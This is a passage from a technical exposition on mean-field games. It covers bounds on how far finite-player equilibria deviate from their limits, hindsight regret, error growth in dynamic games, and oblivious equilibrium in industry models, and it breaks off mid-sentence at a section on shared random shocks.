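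2. Replace the finite aggregate by its limit. If payoffs converge, there is a small number η such that U(a) is within η of u(a, m) for every action a, and U(σ) is within η of u(σ, m). Any effect from the first step goes into η.
3. Use optimality in the limit. Since σ is a best reply to m, u(a, m) is at most u(σ, m).

Putting these together gives

U(a) ≤ u(a, m) + η ≤ u(σ, m) + η ≤ U(σ) + 2η.

No player can gain more than 2η by deviating, so σ is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 2η. If the aggregate is the share of opponents who go out and payoffs are Lipschitz with constant L, η is at most L/(2√(n − 1)), so ε is at most L/√(n − 1).

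This bound can be much larger than the most a player can gain. If the payoff from going out is 1 − p² and there are 101 players, L is 2 and the bound is 0.2, but a player can gain at most 0.0015. The formula for the bias gives η ≈ 0.0023, which lowers the bound to about 0.005. So for smooth payoffs in a one-shot game, ε is of order 1/n.

When the payoff function has a kink, the gain from deviating is of order 1/√n. In the earlier example, crowding does no harm until 40 percent of players are out. If staying home has a payoff of 1, going out with probability 0.4 is a mean-field equilibrium. But in the finite game, going out yields about 0.195/√n less on average than staying home, so a player who switches to always staying home gains 0.4 times that, or about 0.078/√n.

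The second step has to hold for every action, including those that nobody takes. For example, we can add a bet to the original going-out game that pays 2 if fewer than 40 percent of the others are out and nothing otherwise. In the mean-field game with m = 0.4, the share is exactly 40 percent, so the bet pays nothing and going out with probability 0.4 is still an equilibrium. But with 100 opponents, the share falls below 0.4 with probability 0.46, and the bet pays 0.92 on average. A player who switches to it gains 0.32, and the gain rises towards 0.4 as players join. The payoffs of the actions in use still converge, so an analyst who checked only those would miss the problem.

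In games played over time, a deviation can also affect the other players' later behaviour. In *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) based their approach on what they called the Nash certainty equivalence principle, under which the players' individual control rules together produce the mass effect that each rule responds to. They proved a bound of order n^(−1/2) on the gain from deviating, which according to Djete and Touzi was the first for general nonlinear games in continuous time.

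*Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games* (2014) uses the same three steps when players' states follow linear equations and their costs are quadratic. Each player's state enters every other player's equation with a weight of 1/(n − 1), so one player's deviation changes everyone's path slightly. The paper bounds these changes, then replaces the player's costs with and without the deviation by their limits, each with an error of order 1/√n. The original strategy is optimal in the limit problem, so deviating cannot lower the limiting cost.

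If players can exert unlimited effort, one player's deviation might be large enough to affect even a large population. In *Indefinite Linear-Quadratic Partially Observed Mean-Field Game* (2025), the error in the deviator's cost includes a term proportional to the total squared effort divided by n. The paper shows that, for large enough n, the effort adds more to the deviator's cost than it could save. Any deviation that does better than the mean-field strategy must therefore use bounded effort, so the error remains of order 1/√n.

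### Players who are indifferent

The proof assumes that everybody uses σ, but players may not be able to infer σ from the equilibrium aggregate. In the going-out game, both actions are best replies to a share of 0.4. If all 101 players respond by staying home, any one of them could gain 0.4 by going out instead.

*The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2025) illustrates the difficulty using an example in which drivers choose between two routes. The travel time on the wide route equals the share of drivers who take it, and the travel time on the narrow route is twice the share who take that one. In the limit, one third of drivers take the narrow route, the travel time on both routes is 2/3, and no driver has a reason to prefer either. Assigning routes centrally is impractical for a large population.

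Chen and colleagues solve this by having players with the same payoff function use the same strategy. In any equilibrium of the limit game, each player's strategy can be replaced by the average of the strategies used by everyone who shares their payoff function. The aggregate does not change, and a mixture of best replies is a best reply, so the result is still an equilibrium. Each player in the finite game then uses the strategy for their own payoff function, and Chen and colleagues call this the direct strategy profile. In the routing game, each driver takes the narrow route with probability 1/3.

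With n drivers, counting the driver's own car, the expected travel times are (2n + 4)/(3n) on the narrow route and (2n + 1)/(3n) on the wide one. A driver who always takes the wide route saves 1/(3n), or 0.0033 with 100 drivers. This error comes entirely from the weight of the driver's own car, because travel times are linear in the shares and random variation therefore doesn't affect their expected values.

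Chen and colleagues suggest that navigation apps already work much like this, since drivers typically pick at random among several recommended routes. This works only if drivers pick with the right probabilities. If they chose each of the two routes with equal probability, travel times would be 1 on the narrow route and 0.5 on the wide one, and any driver could save 0.25 on average by always taking the wide route.

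When players have many different payoff functions, the method also requires that players with similar payoffs behave similarly, except in cases that have probability zero in the limit. Chen and colleagues show how it can fail otherwise. Each player has a number i between 0 and 1, chooses 0 or 1, and receives i plus the squared distance between their choice and the share of players who choose 1. Players therefore want to be in the minority. Suppose players choose 1 with probability 1 − i if i is irrational, and always choose 1 if i is rational. Rational numbers make up a negligible part of the interval, so the share choosing 1 is 1/2, every player is indifferent, and this is an equilibrium of the limit game. But if the n players in the finite game have the numbers 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, every i is rational, so all players choose 1 and each could gain (1 − 1/n)² by switching.

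The example is contrived, and it is easy to fix by having every player choose 1 with probability 1 − i. The condition always holds when there are finitely many payoff functions. The earlier rule of going out when h is below 0.5 also satisfies it. Behaviour jumps at that cutoff, but a player whose h is drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly there.

It is harder to explain why an indifferent player would randomise with the right probability. In an ε-equilibrium the player loses almost nothing by doing so, but that is not a reason to do it. If tastes differ, so that h varies from player to player, nearly everyone strictly prefers one action and nobody needs to randomise. Chen and colleagues cite Andreu Mas-Colell's 1984 theorem that the limit game has an equilibrium without randomisation if there are finitely many actions and no single payoff function belongs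 to a positive share of the players. The resulting strategies are nearly optimal in finite games under the same continuity condition as before.

### Guarantees for every player

Chen and colleagues use a weaker definition of ε-equilibrium than usual, in which a share ε of the players may gain more than ε by deviating. A bound on the average gain also permits large gains for a few players. If one player in a population of n could gain 1 by deviating and nobody else could gain anything, the average gain would be 1/n.

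Djete and Touzi close most of this gap in a model where players start in different states, such as levels of wealth. Each player takes an action and moves to a final state, which also depends on chance and on the distribution of everyone's starting states, actions and final states. A player's payoff depends on how likely each final state is, given the player's own starting state.

The error bound requires that a change in the population move a player's final state by at most c times the size of that change, where c is less than 1 but can vary between players. Because each player's final state depends on other players' final states, an error in the aggregate feeds back on itself. If c is 0.9 for everyone, the feedback can add nine times the original sampling error. If c were 1, the bound would be infinite.

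The guarantee depends on how the condition measures a change in the population. The stronger condition, which Djete and Touzi call W₀-Lipschitz, uses a Wasserstein distance in which each player's move counts as at most one unit. One player can then change the distribution by at most 1/n, however extreme their state. The largest gain any player could get by deviating goes to zero, uniformly over all starting states.

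The more usual condition, W_p-Lipschitz continuity, uses the average of the p-th powers of the distances that players move, with p between 1 and 2 in the one-period theorem. A player at distance R from the rest can contribute about Rᵖ/n to this average, so a single very rich player might shift average wealth noticeably. The uniform guarantee therefore covers only players who start within a distance n^δ of the origin, where δ can be any number below 1/p, because for them Rᵖ/n goes to zero as n grows.

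The uncovered share is usually tiny. Suppose 10,000 players draw their starting states independently from a distribution whose mean square is 1. With p = 1 and δ = 0.9, the radius is about 4,000, and by Chebyshev's inequality the chance that any player starts outside it is below 0.001. With p = 2 and δ = 0.45, the radius is 63, and on average at most 2.5 of the 10,000 players start outside it. For players in the tails, Djete and Touzi prove that the gain from deviating goes to zero on average over starting states, but not uniformly. They do not give a rate for either result, so an analyst cannot use the theorem to calculate how many players are enough.

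### Regret after the fact

Players can choose optimal strategies beforehand and still wish afterward that they had acted differently. Gradwohl and Kalai call a set of strategies (ε, ρ)-stable if the probability that some player could have gained more than ε by acting differently is at most ρ. The strategies are hindsight stable when ε and ρ are both small.

In the going-out game, players who go out regret it if more than 40 percent of the others are out, and players who stay home regret it if fewer are. If each player goes out with probability 0.4, the probability that any player regrets their choice by more than 0.05 is about 0.22 with 101 players, 0.001 with 1,001 and 2 × 10⁻²⁴ with 10,001. The expected gain from deviating is exactly zero in all three cases.

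Adding players can make regret rare even in games where it is common with two. In an example from Kalai, each player is an extrovert with probability 2/3 and an introvert otherwise. Two players choose between computers I and M, and extroverts want to match the other player while introverts want to differ. It is an equilibrium for extroverts to choose I and introverts M, but at least one player regrets their choice whenever the pair includes an introvert, which happens with probability 5/9. With 101 players, suppose an extrovert's payoff is the fraction of the other players they match, and an introvert's is the fraction they don't match. Then nobody regrets their choice unless extroverts are in the minority, which happens with probability about 0.0003.

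Kalai's theorem covers a whole family of games at once. It assumes that

- the game is anonymous, so each player's payoff depends on their own type and action and on the shares of opponents with each combination of type and action;
- payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and are uniformly equicontinuous, so that for each ε the same δ works for every payoff function in the family;
- there are finitely many possible types and actions;
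- the players' types are independent.

Then for every ε > 0 there are constants A and B, with B less than 1, such that in every equilibrium of every game in the family with n or more players, there is a probability of at most ABⁿ that at least one player could have gained more than ε by choosing differently.

The anonymity assumption is less restrictive here than it sounds, because players may have different payoff functions and different chances of being each type. For example, if sellers care only about what buyers do, an analyst can define "buyer" and "seller" types and assign each player one of them with certainty. The continuity assumption is more restrictive. It rules out payoffs that depend on √n times the error in the share, and the earlier example in which everyone wants to match a single expert.

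The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that the shares of all k combinations of type and action are within δ of their expected values except with probability at most 2k·exp(−2δ²n). By continuity, the gain from switching between two given actions hardly varies within this region. So a switch that brings a large gain at one outcome in the region brings a large gain at all of them, and hence on average. But in equilibrium no switch brings a gain on average, so regret in the region must be small. The constants are A = 2k and B = exp(−2δ²), with A increased if necessary to cover small games.

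The bound is exponential because ε, and therefore δ, stays fixed as the number of players grows. Typical regret still shrinks only like 1/√n, so the exponential bound is consistent with the rate Huang and colleagues found for the gain from deviating. When ε is small, B is close to 1, so the bound falls slowly. To limit regret in the going-out game to a little over 0.1, we can take δ = 0.05, which gives A = 4 and B ≈ 0.995. The bound then falls below 1% at about 1,200 players.

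Because the theorem covers every equilibrium, we can also use it to predict behaviour without knowing which equilibrium the players are in. In the going-out game, if the share of players who go out were far from 1 − h, either those who went out or those who stayed home would regret their choice. Gradwohl and Kalai infer that this share is very likely to be close to 1 − h in any equilibrium, and that a policy that raises h by 0.1 will lower the share by about 0.1.

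Later work relaxes several assumptions. Carmona and Podczeck (2012), in *Ex-post stability of Bayes–Nash equilibria of large games*, allow types and actions to come from any compact metric space, such as an interval of possible prices. Deb and Kalai (2015), in *Stability in large Bayesian games with heterogeneous players*, also drop anonymity, so a player's payoff can depend on who takes which action, as long as no single opponent affects it much.

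Chen and colleagues extend the idea to mean-field strategies, which need not be exact equilibria of the finite game. Under their continuity condition, the actions that players actually take form an approximate equilibrium with probability approaching one, although again a small share of players may have more to gain by deviating.

A weaker kind of stability holds even if some players are very influential. Gradwohl and Kalai describe a result by Gradwohl and Omer Reingold, in which players see the types and actions of only a random sample of the others. If types are independent, the sample is not too large and there are finitely many actions, players are unlikely to gain much by switching. In the expert example, a follower who sees ten random players out of a million almost certainly does not see the expert.

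### Leaks and unexpected behaviour

Even when an equilibrium is hindsight stable, partial information about the outcome can tempt a player to switch. In Kalai's example, a parent decides not to insure a child's car. The parent is unlikely to learn of an accident and seriously regret the decision. Regret on partial information is more likely, because the parent may wish for insurance whenever the child comes home late at night.

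Kalai bounds this effect in games whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An outcome is bad for a player if they would regret their choice by more than ε. Switching gains at most 1 at bad outcomes and at most ε at others. So if a player learns something that makes the expected gain from switching exceed ε + ζ, they must now give bad outcomes a total probability above ζ. If each player's bad outcomes had probability at most ρ beforehand, a given player learns such information with probability at most ρ/ζ, and at least one of the n players does with probability at most nρ/ζ.

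The exponential rate matters here because nABⁿ/ζ still goes to zero. If ρ fell only like 1/n, the bound would not shrink. With 10,001 players in the going-out game, the probability that anyone ever receives information that makes switching worth more than 0.06 is below 10⁻¹⁷, even if people move one after another and watch the streets before deciding.

These results assume that the other players keep to their strategies after seeing a deviation. Kalai considers a game in which a million women and then a million men choose, one at a time, between computers I and M. Everyone wants to match as many others as possible, but the men would rather match on I and the women on M. If everybody plans to choose I, the first woman might switch to M in the hope that the rest will follow. By backward induction, they would, since the only subgame-perfect outcome is for everyone to choose M. But she gains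 only if more than 90 percent of all the players join her, and each of the next women faces much the same risk. Kalai therefore regards the plan to choose I as far more credible than it would be with one woman and one man.

Some players may also ignore the equilibrium. If t opponents in the going-out game act arbitrarily and the rest go out with probability 0.4, a player can gain at most 0.24t/(n − 1) on average by deviating. With 1,001 players, 50 of whom always go out, the possible gain is only 0.012. Gradwohl and Kalai report more generally that if no player has much influence, every equilibrium remains approximately optimal when a fixed fraction of the players act arbitrarily. In anonymous games without this restriction, at least one equilibrium can remain approximately optimal when the number of such players is of order √n.

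### The television example

Kalai's theorem requires independent types, and Gradwohl and Kalai show what can happen when types are not independent. On the evening of the game, a television programme is equally likely to be good or bad. Each player has a 2/3 chance of being a discriminating viewer, who knows the quality and prefers to go out exactly when the programme is bad. The other players do not know the programme's quality or care about it. They receive 0.5 if they stay home and 1 − p if they go out.

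Suppose the indifferent players go out with probability x. In a large population, the share of players out is close to x/3 if the programme is good, because all the discriminating viewers stay home, and close to 2/3 + x/3 if it is bad. An indifferent player learns nothing about the quality from being indifferent, so they expect a share of (1 + x)/3. Going out and staying home are equally good when this expected share is 1/2, which gives x = 1/2.

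| | Good programme | Bad programme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players out | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Payoff from going out | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Payoff from staying home for an indifferent player | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An indifferent player who stays home when the programme is good, or goes out when it is bad, would have gained 1/3 by doing the opposite. About half of the indifferent players therefore regret their choice every evening, however large the population.

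No other value of x would prevent regret. When the programme is good, at most 1/3 of players go out and each receives a payoff of at least 2/3, which is at least 1/6 more than they would have received at home. When it is bad, at least 2/3 go out, and their payoff is at most 1/3, at least 1/6 less than staying home would have given them. Indifferent players must choose before they know whether the programme is good, so either choice leads to a regret of at least 1/6 half the time.

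The strategies are still an equilibrium. Before the quality is known, an indifferent player who goes out has an even chance of getting a payoff 1/3 higher or 1/3 lower than at home. Each opponent goes out with probability 1/2 overall, so the expected payoff from going out is exactly 0.5 for any number of players, and no strategy has a higher expected payoff. The three-step proof still works if the limit keeps a separate aggregate for each quality and averages the payoffs, because the proof only compares expected payoffs.

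The assumption that players learn nothing useful before they act is the one that fails. An indifferent player who sees a crowded street from the window can infer that the programme is bad, so they should stay home. An analyst can therefore recommend these strategies if everyone must commit at the same time, but not if people can watch each other first.

Shared uncertainty does not always cause regret. In the weather game where everyone sees the weather, the share of players who go out settles at the level where going out and staying home are equally good that day. The television audience example differs because the indifferent players do not know something that changes what the whole crowd does.

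Gradwohl and Kalai suggest that players can learn the programme's quality through repetition. Suppose the programme is a daily series whose quality stays the same, and everyone learns each evening's share afterwards. Players can infer the quality from a share near 1/6 or 5/6 on the first evening. From then on, if the series is good, the indifferent players all go out, which makes the share 1/3 and their payoff 2/3. If it is bad, they all stay home, since going out would give them a payoff of only 1/3.

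## How approximation errors grow when the game is played over time

When the television series runs every evening, players react to how many people went out. If by chance slightly more people go out today than the mean-field limit predicts, tomorrow's players respond to the actual turnout, but tomorrow's prediction is based on the wrong one. The error may then fade or grow, depending on how strongly the players respond.

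In a dynamic game, each player has a state, such as a location, a stock of savings or a firm's capacity, and the aggregate is the distribution of states across players. Each period, players choose actions, and a player's next state depends on their current state, their action, chance and sometimes the aggregate. If everyone follows a given strategy, a fixed rule turns each period's distribution into the next period's in the mean-field limit, but a finite population follows this rule only on average.

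### The error recursion

Suppose n players repeat the going-out game every evening. Each player's state is whether they were out the evening before. Everyone learns the share Mₜ who went out on evening t and then goes out on the next evening with probability f(Mₜ), independently of the others. In the limit, the share follows mₜ₊₁ = f(mₜ). The error on the next evening has two parts:

Mₜ₊₁ − mₜ₊₁ = [Mₜ₊₁ − f(Mₜ)] + [f(Mₜ) − f(mₜ)].

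The first part is new sampling error. Its average size is at most 1/(2√n), which we can call s. The second part is the old error after players have reacted to it. If f has Lipschitz constant L, this part is at most L times the old error. So if eₜ is the average size of the error on evening t,

eₜ₊₁ ≤ s + Leₜ.

Starting from no error and applying this T times gives

e_T ≤ s(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

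If L is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − L), so the error stays below s/(1 − L) however long the game lasts. If L is 1, the bound is Ts. If L is above 1, the bound is s(L^T − 1)/(L − 1), which grows exponentially with T. The table shows how many players it takes to guarantee an average error of at most 0.05.

| L | After 10 evenings | After 50 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
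| 1.5 | 1.3 million | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

These numbers are pessimistic because the bound adds the errors from different evenings as if they all had the same sign. If f is linear, the variances of those errors add instead, and L² replaces L in the sum. With L = 1, 5,000 players are then enough for 50 evenings. If L is above 1, the error still grows exponentially with the number of evenings.

In the going-out game, people who hear about a crowd are likely to stay home the next evening. Suppose each player goes out with probability f(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x when a share x went out the evening before. In the limit, 40 percent go out every evening, since f(0.4) = 0.4. With 10,000 players, the standard deviation of the share settles at about 0.0057, slightly more than the 0.0049 of the one-shot game.

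If players react three times as strongly, f(x) = 1 − 1.5x, or 0 where this is negative. The limit still predicts that 40 percent go out every evening. But with 10,000 players, the standard deviation of the fraction going out is about 0.03 after five evenings and 0.17 after nine. Soon afterwards, the players begin to alternate forever between all going out one evening and all staying home the next. With a million players, this alternation would start less than six evenings later.

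L is the worst-case slope of f over all values of the share. While errors are small, their growth depends on the slope of f along the predicted path, so a steep stretch of f has little effect if the path stays well away from it. Because the slopes multiply, a shallow slope on one evening can offset a steep one on the evening before.

### Propagation of chaos

Everyone reacts to the previous evening's share, so the players' choices on a given evening are independent only once we know that share. Players who start out independent nevertheless remain nearly independent. This result is called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence.

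The usual proof is a coupling argument that pairs each player with an imaginary twin. Each evening, player i draws a random number Uᵢ between 0 and 1 and goes out if Uᵢ is below f(Mₜ). The twin uses the same Uᵢ but compares it with f(mₜ). Because mₜ is not random, the twins do not react to anyone's choices, so they are exactly independent.

A player and their twin do different things only if Uᵢ falls between f(Mₜ) and f(mₜ), which has probability at most L|Mₜ − mₜ|. There are two reasons why Mₜ can differ from mₜ. Some players may have differed from their twins that evening, and the share of twins who went out has a sampling error of its own. So if dₜ is the probability that a player differs from their twin on evening t,

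dₜ₊₁ ≤ L(dₜ + s).

With L = 0.5, dₜ never exceeds s. For 10,000 players, s is 0.005, so any ten given players all match their twins on a given evening with probability at least 0.95. Treating the ten as independent therefore gives the probability of any event involving them that evening with an error of at most 0.05. If L is above 1, the bound on dₜ grows like Lᵗ.

The result is about small groups. About 50 of the 10,000 players may differ from their twins on the same evening, possibly all in the same direction, which would move the share as much as ordinary sampling error does.

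*Large strategic dynamic interactions* uses a related coupling that constructs the path players imagine and the actual path from the same random draws. The two paths are then identical with high probability, and that probability depends on both the number of players and the number of periods.

### A commute that stays balanced until it doesn't

The same paper gives an example in which small errors disappear immediately but a single large one is permanent. Each day, n drivers choose between two roads, E and W. If between 49% and 51% of them took W the day before, each driver picks a road at random with equal probability. Otherwise, they all take the road that had fewer drivers the day before.

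In the infinite-population limit, exactly half the drivers take each road every day. In a finite population, the split eventually leaves the band by chance. All the drivers then take the emptier road, which makes it the fuller one, so from then on the whole population switches between E and W every day.

With 10,000 drivers, the share on W has a standard deviation of 0.005, so the edges of the band are two standard deviations away. The split has about a 4.5% chance of leaving the band each day, so the predicted balance lasts about 22 days on average. With 1,000 drivers it lasts about two days. With 100,000 drivers the edges are more than six standard deviations away, and the balance lasts about 11 million years.

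If the travel time on a road equals the share of drivers on it, the limit predicts a travel time of 0.5. After the collapse it is 1, and a driver who took the other road alone would save almost all of that time. The drivers' strategy is therefore close to optimal if the game ends long before a collapse is likely, but very poor if the game continues long after that point.

The error recursion doesn't help here because no finite L covers the whole range. Inside the band, drivers ignore the split, so L is effectively 0 and yesterday's error has no effect, but at the edge of the band their behaviour jumps. It is better to bound the chance of ever leaving the band by multiplying the number of periods by the chance of leaving in a single period. By Hoeffding's inequality, the single-period chance is at most 2 exp(−0.0002n), so the time the balance lasts grows exponentially with the number of drivers.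 In the going-out example, where players reacted strongly, that time grew only with the logarithm of the number of players.

Kalai and Shmaya rule out such jumps by assuming that players see only a smoothed version of the aggregate. In their hat game, for instance, a true share of 0.29 is reported as 0.3 with probability 0.9 and as 0.2 with probability 0.1. They prove that, over m periods, the predicted probability of any event involving the reports is within

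C·m·√(log n/n)

of the true one. The error grows in proportion to m, and not exponentially, because players react only to the reports. As long as the reports in the finite game match those in the limit, players in both have the same information, and errors in the underlying shares have no further effect. Each period just adds another small chance that the reports diverge.

For any fixed n, the bound eventually becomes too large to be useful as the game gets longer. Keeping it small requires n to grow faster than m². The constant is also large. With one type of player, two actions and reports rounded as above, the proof gives C = 32, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 over ten periods takes about 200 million players. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for deciding whether a particular game has enough players.

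### How many players a long game can require

The players in these examples followed a fixed rule, whether or not it was in their interest. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) studies how much one of n players could gain in total over T periods by deviating from a mean-field equilibrium strategy while the others keep to it. The games have finitely many states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 in each period. Rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are Lipschitz in the distribution of states.

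Their upper bound on the gain is of order

T²(1 + L + … + L^(T−1))/√n,

where L now measures how much the rule for the whole distribution can magnify a difference between two distributions in one period. The sum in brackets comes from the same recursion as before. For L below 1, the bound is of order T²/√n, and for L = 1 it is of order T³/√n. For L above 1, the number of players needed to keep it small grows roughly like L^(2T).

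A better proof could not remove the exponential growth in general. Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions in which the mean-field strategy fails unless n is at least of order 2^T. With fewer players, each could gain an amount proportional to T by deviating, or a fixed amount per period. For T = 20, 2^T is about a million, and for T = 50 it is about 10¹⁵.

Players in this game start on the left or the right with equal probability. They choose one of two actions, pass through an intermediate state and then move to the left or the right again, with probabilities that depend on how many players came from each side. An even split leads to another even split, so with infinitely many players the split stays even forever, and the only equilibrium is to choose between the actions at random. With n players, the first split is typically uneven by about 1/√n, and the imbalance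 grows at least fivefold every two periods. At that rate it becomes large after about six periods with 10,000 players and about nine with a million. Soon all the players are on the same side, where choosing at random earns a player significantly less than choosing the better action.

The mean-field limit gives the wrong strategy for the finite game, even though that game is not especially difficult. Yardim and colleagues note that another simple strategy, the same in every period, does well over a long horizon. If everyone uses it, the most a player could gain per period by switching is of order log n/T.

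They find a similar pattern in games that never end, where a reward t periods away counts for γᵗ as much as one today. If the rule that updates the distribution each period never magnifies differences, the gain from deviating is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√n). Without that condition, for any γ above about 0.71, there are games in which the gain shrinks no faster than n^(−log₂(1/γ)). In these games the error at least doubles every two periods while the weight on rewards is multiplied by γ², so later errors matter more than early ones when 2γ² is above 1. With γ = 0.9, halving the gain can take about 96 times as many players, compared with four times as many at the 1/√n rate. With γ = 0.99, it can take about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many.

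Many mean field game models avoid this problem by assuming that the aggregate affects rewards but not movements between states. Then L is at most 1. If each player's strategy also depends only on their own state and the date, players never influence one another's states. States that start independent therefore stay exactly independent, and the error in the aggregate is ordinary sampling error in every period. So the first thing to check in a dynamic game is whether the aggregate affects how players' states change or only their rewards.

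### Oblivious equilibrium

Economists who study competition between firms have used this separation to make large models manageable. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2005), in *Oblivious Equilibrium*, proposed a mean-field approximation in which firms ignore the current state of their industry. A firm's state might be its product quality. In each period, firms decide whether to invest in better quality or leave the industry, and new firms can pay a fixed cost to enter. The existing firms then earn profits that depend on their own quality and their competitors'.

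The standard solution for such a model is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy can depend on the current states of all firms and is optimal whatever those states are. Such an equilibrium is rarely possible to compute. According to *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2008), just storing the strategy for 20 firms with 40 possible states each would take more than 20 million gigabytes.

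An oblivious strategy depends only on the firm's own state. In an oblivious equilibrium,

- firms assume that the industry always stays at its long-run average, and this is the average that their strategies produce;
- each firm's strategy maximises its expected discounted profits under that assumption;
- a new firm expects to earn back exactly the cost of entry, or else no firms enter.

The first two conditions are the consistency and optimality conditions of a mean-field equilibrium. A firm's next state depends only on its own investment and luck, so firms that use oblivious strategies do not affect one another's states, and errors cannot build up. The industry still fluctuates around its average, and a firm that tracked the fluctuations could earn more. The approximation is good if this extra profit is small.

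*Industry dynamics* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2011) bounds this extra profit by comparing actual profits with the profits firms would earn if the industry stayed at its average. If the expected difference is at most δ in every period and the discount factor is 0.95, the discounted differences add up to at most δ/(1 − 0.95) = 20δ. This bound applies once to the oblivious strategy and once to the best alternative, so a firm can gain at most 40δ by watching the industry.

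As the market grows, δ goes to zero if no small group of firms dominates. A firm's average gain from watching the industry, taken over the conditions that occur in the long run, then also goes to zero. The firm might still gain a lot under very unusual conditions. The result also requires all shocks to be idiosyncratic.

### Why dominant firms break the approximation

The approximation can be poor even when there are many firms. The 2008 article gives the example of the software industry, where a firm that ignored Microsoft's current position would do badly no matter how many small competitors there were. This is the problem of unequal weights again, except that here the weights result from the firms' own investments.

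Weintraub and colleagues rule it out with a light-tail condition. Let g(x) be the largest proportional effect on any firm's profit of a small change in the share of firms in state x, per unit of that change. Let X be the state of a firm picked at random from the long-run distribution. The condition requires that g(x) is finite for every x and that, for every ε > 0, there is a state z such that states beyond z contribute at most ε to the average of g(X) in markets of every size. This is the uniform integrability condition from earlier, applied to a random firm's influence instead of a payoff. It holds whenever there are finitely many states and g is finite.

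In one standard model, consumers choose among products according to quality, price and personal taste, and g(x) is proportional to x^θ, where θ measures how much they care about quality. If θ is at most 1, the condition holds whenever the average quality is finite. Firms can therefore be quite unequal, as in a lognormal distribution, but the distribution cannot have a tail that follows Zipf's law. In this model, any equilibrium of the infinite industry in which firms enter satisfies the condition automatically, because otherwise competition from giant firms would leave newcomers no profit to recover the cost of entry.

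The approximation can fail in other models, so it needs checking. The 2011 paper describes an industry in which every surviving firm moves up one state each period. In the mean-field equilibrium, a firm in state x survives with probability (x/(x + 1))². Multiplying these probabilities shows that the number of firms in state x is proportional to 1/x², so the average state is infinite. As the market grows, the largest firm's state grows about as fast as the number of firms, and the industry average does not converge. Part of each firm's profit depends on how far that average is from its predicted value. The limit sets this part to zero, but its expected value stays above a fixed positive number in every finite market. Firms that base their decisions on the limit therefore leave the industry too early.

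The light-tail condition applies to the equilibrium rather than the model's inputs, so an analyst has to compute the equilibrium before checking it. The condition also concerns growing markets, so it does not show whether a given industry is large enough for the approximation to be accurate. The working-paper version of *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2005) derives computable error bounds for particular models. In its experiments, the approximation was often useful with hundreds of firms and sometimes with tens.

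The number of firms and their concentration are imperfect guides to how well the approximation works. Weintraub and colleagues report one example in which it works well although the four largest firms have nearly the whole market, and another in which it works badly until there are more than a thousand firms. The difference depends partly on how strongly competitors affect one another's profits, so it is worth computing the bounds.

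If the bounds are too large, the analyst can take the dominant firms out of the average. Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub (2013), in *Oblivious Equilibrium for Concentrated Industries*, define a partially oblivious equilibrium, in which every firm tracks the current states of a few dominant firms and uses the long-run average only for the rest. This is similar to treating the computer expert's choice as a separate variable in the earlier example. In their computational experiments, the new equilibrium was often close to the Markov perfect one in concentrated industries where the fully oblivious equilibrium was not. They also derive error bounds that can be used when the Markov perfect equilibrium is impossible to compute. Each additional dominant firm adds computation, so researchers have to trade a more exact solution against a more realistic model of the industry.

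### Bounds that cover the whole game

A bound on the average error in each period doesn't show how likely the aggregate is to stray from the approximation at some point during the game. Delarue, Lacker and Ramanan (2018), in *From the Master Equation to Mean Field Game Limit Theory*, address this question for continuous-time games with a fixed end date. They study the exact equilibrium of the n-player game, in which each player controls a d-dimensional state subject to random noise. They call their assumptions "admittedly very strong". One is that the master equation has a smooth solution. That solution gives a player's expected future cost as a function of time, the player's own state and the distribution of everyone's states.

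The proof uses another coupling. It compares the real players with a second population that has the same starting states and the same noise, but whose members apply the limiting strategy to the actual distribution of states in their own population. The average squared distance between a player's path and the counterpart's path is at most of order 1/n². The mean squared sampling error in an ordinary average is of order 1/n, so replacing the exact equilibrium strategy with the limiting one adds very little to the error. The proof must then show that the second population stays close to the limit.

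Suppose there is no common noise and the starting states have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Then the probability that the Wasserstein distance between the actual and predicted distributions ever exceeds a is at most

3n exp(−δa²n),

provided that n is at least C/min(a, a^(d+8)). Apart from the factor 3n, this has the same form as Hoeffding's bound. The constants C and δ do not depend on n, but they do depend on the length of the game and on how sensitive the players are to the distribution. An analyst who extends the end date therefore has to expect worse constants, and the theorem does not give their values.

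With one coordinate and a = 0.1, the proviso requires n to be at least a billion times C. Delarue and colleagues say that the exponent d + 8 is larger than necessary and comes from requiring the distributions to be close at all times at once. If the distributions only have to be close at any single given time, n in the same example only has to be about 100 times the square of a constant. Delarue and colleagues also bound the distance between the equilibrium distributions of games with different numbers of players, so a game with fewer players can approximate a larger one if both are big enough.

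They also prove a large deviation principle, which describes how quickly the probability of an unlikely path falls as the number of players grows. With n players, the probability that the population follows a path ν other than the predicted one is roughly exp(−nI(ν)), where the rate function I measures how improbable the path is per player. In the commute example, the rate for leaving the band on a given day is about 0.0002, so every 10,000 additional drivers make leaving it at least seven times less likely.

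The full large deviation principle holds only without common noise. With common noise, Delarue and colleagues prove a weak version, in which the usual upper bound on probabilities covers only compact sets of paths. The principle weakens because a shared shock can push the whole population away from its expected path, and adding players doesn't make this less likely. The population's average state can then move arbitrarily far while the rate function stays at zero. In the extreme case where every player's state equals the common noise, adding players brings the distribution no closer to a fixed path, and the concentration bounds also fail.

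## Games played over time with shared random shocks

If random shocks keep hitting all players at once, adding players can make the aggregate settle on a path that depends on the shocks, but not on a fixed path. The mean-field limit then gives a separate prediction for each possible history of shocks, and each player's best strategy usually depends on that history too.

### From a fixed path to a random one

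Suppose a share x of players went out yesterday. Each player now goes out with probability 0.7 − 0.5x if this evening is fine and 0.5 − 0.5x if it is wet. Both kinds of weather are equally likely, independently of earlier evenings, and everyone sees the weather before deciding. With infinitely many players, the share follows

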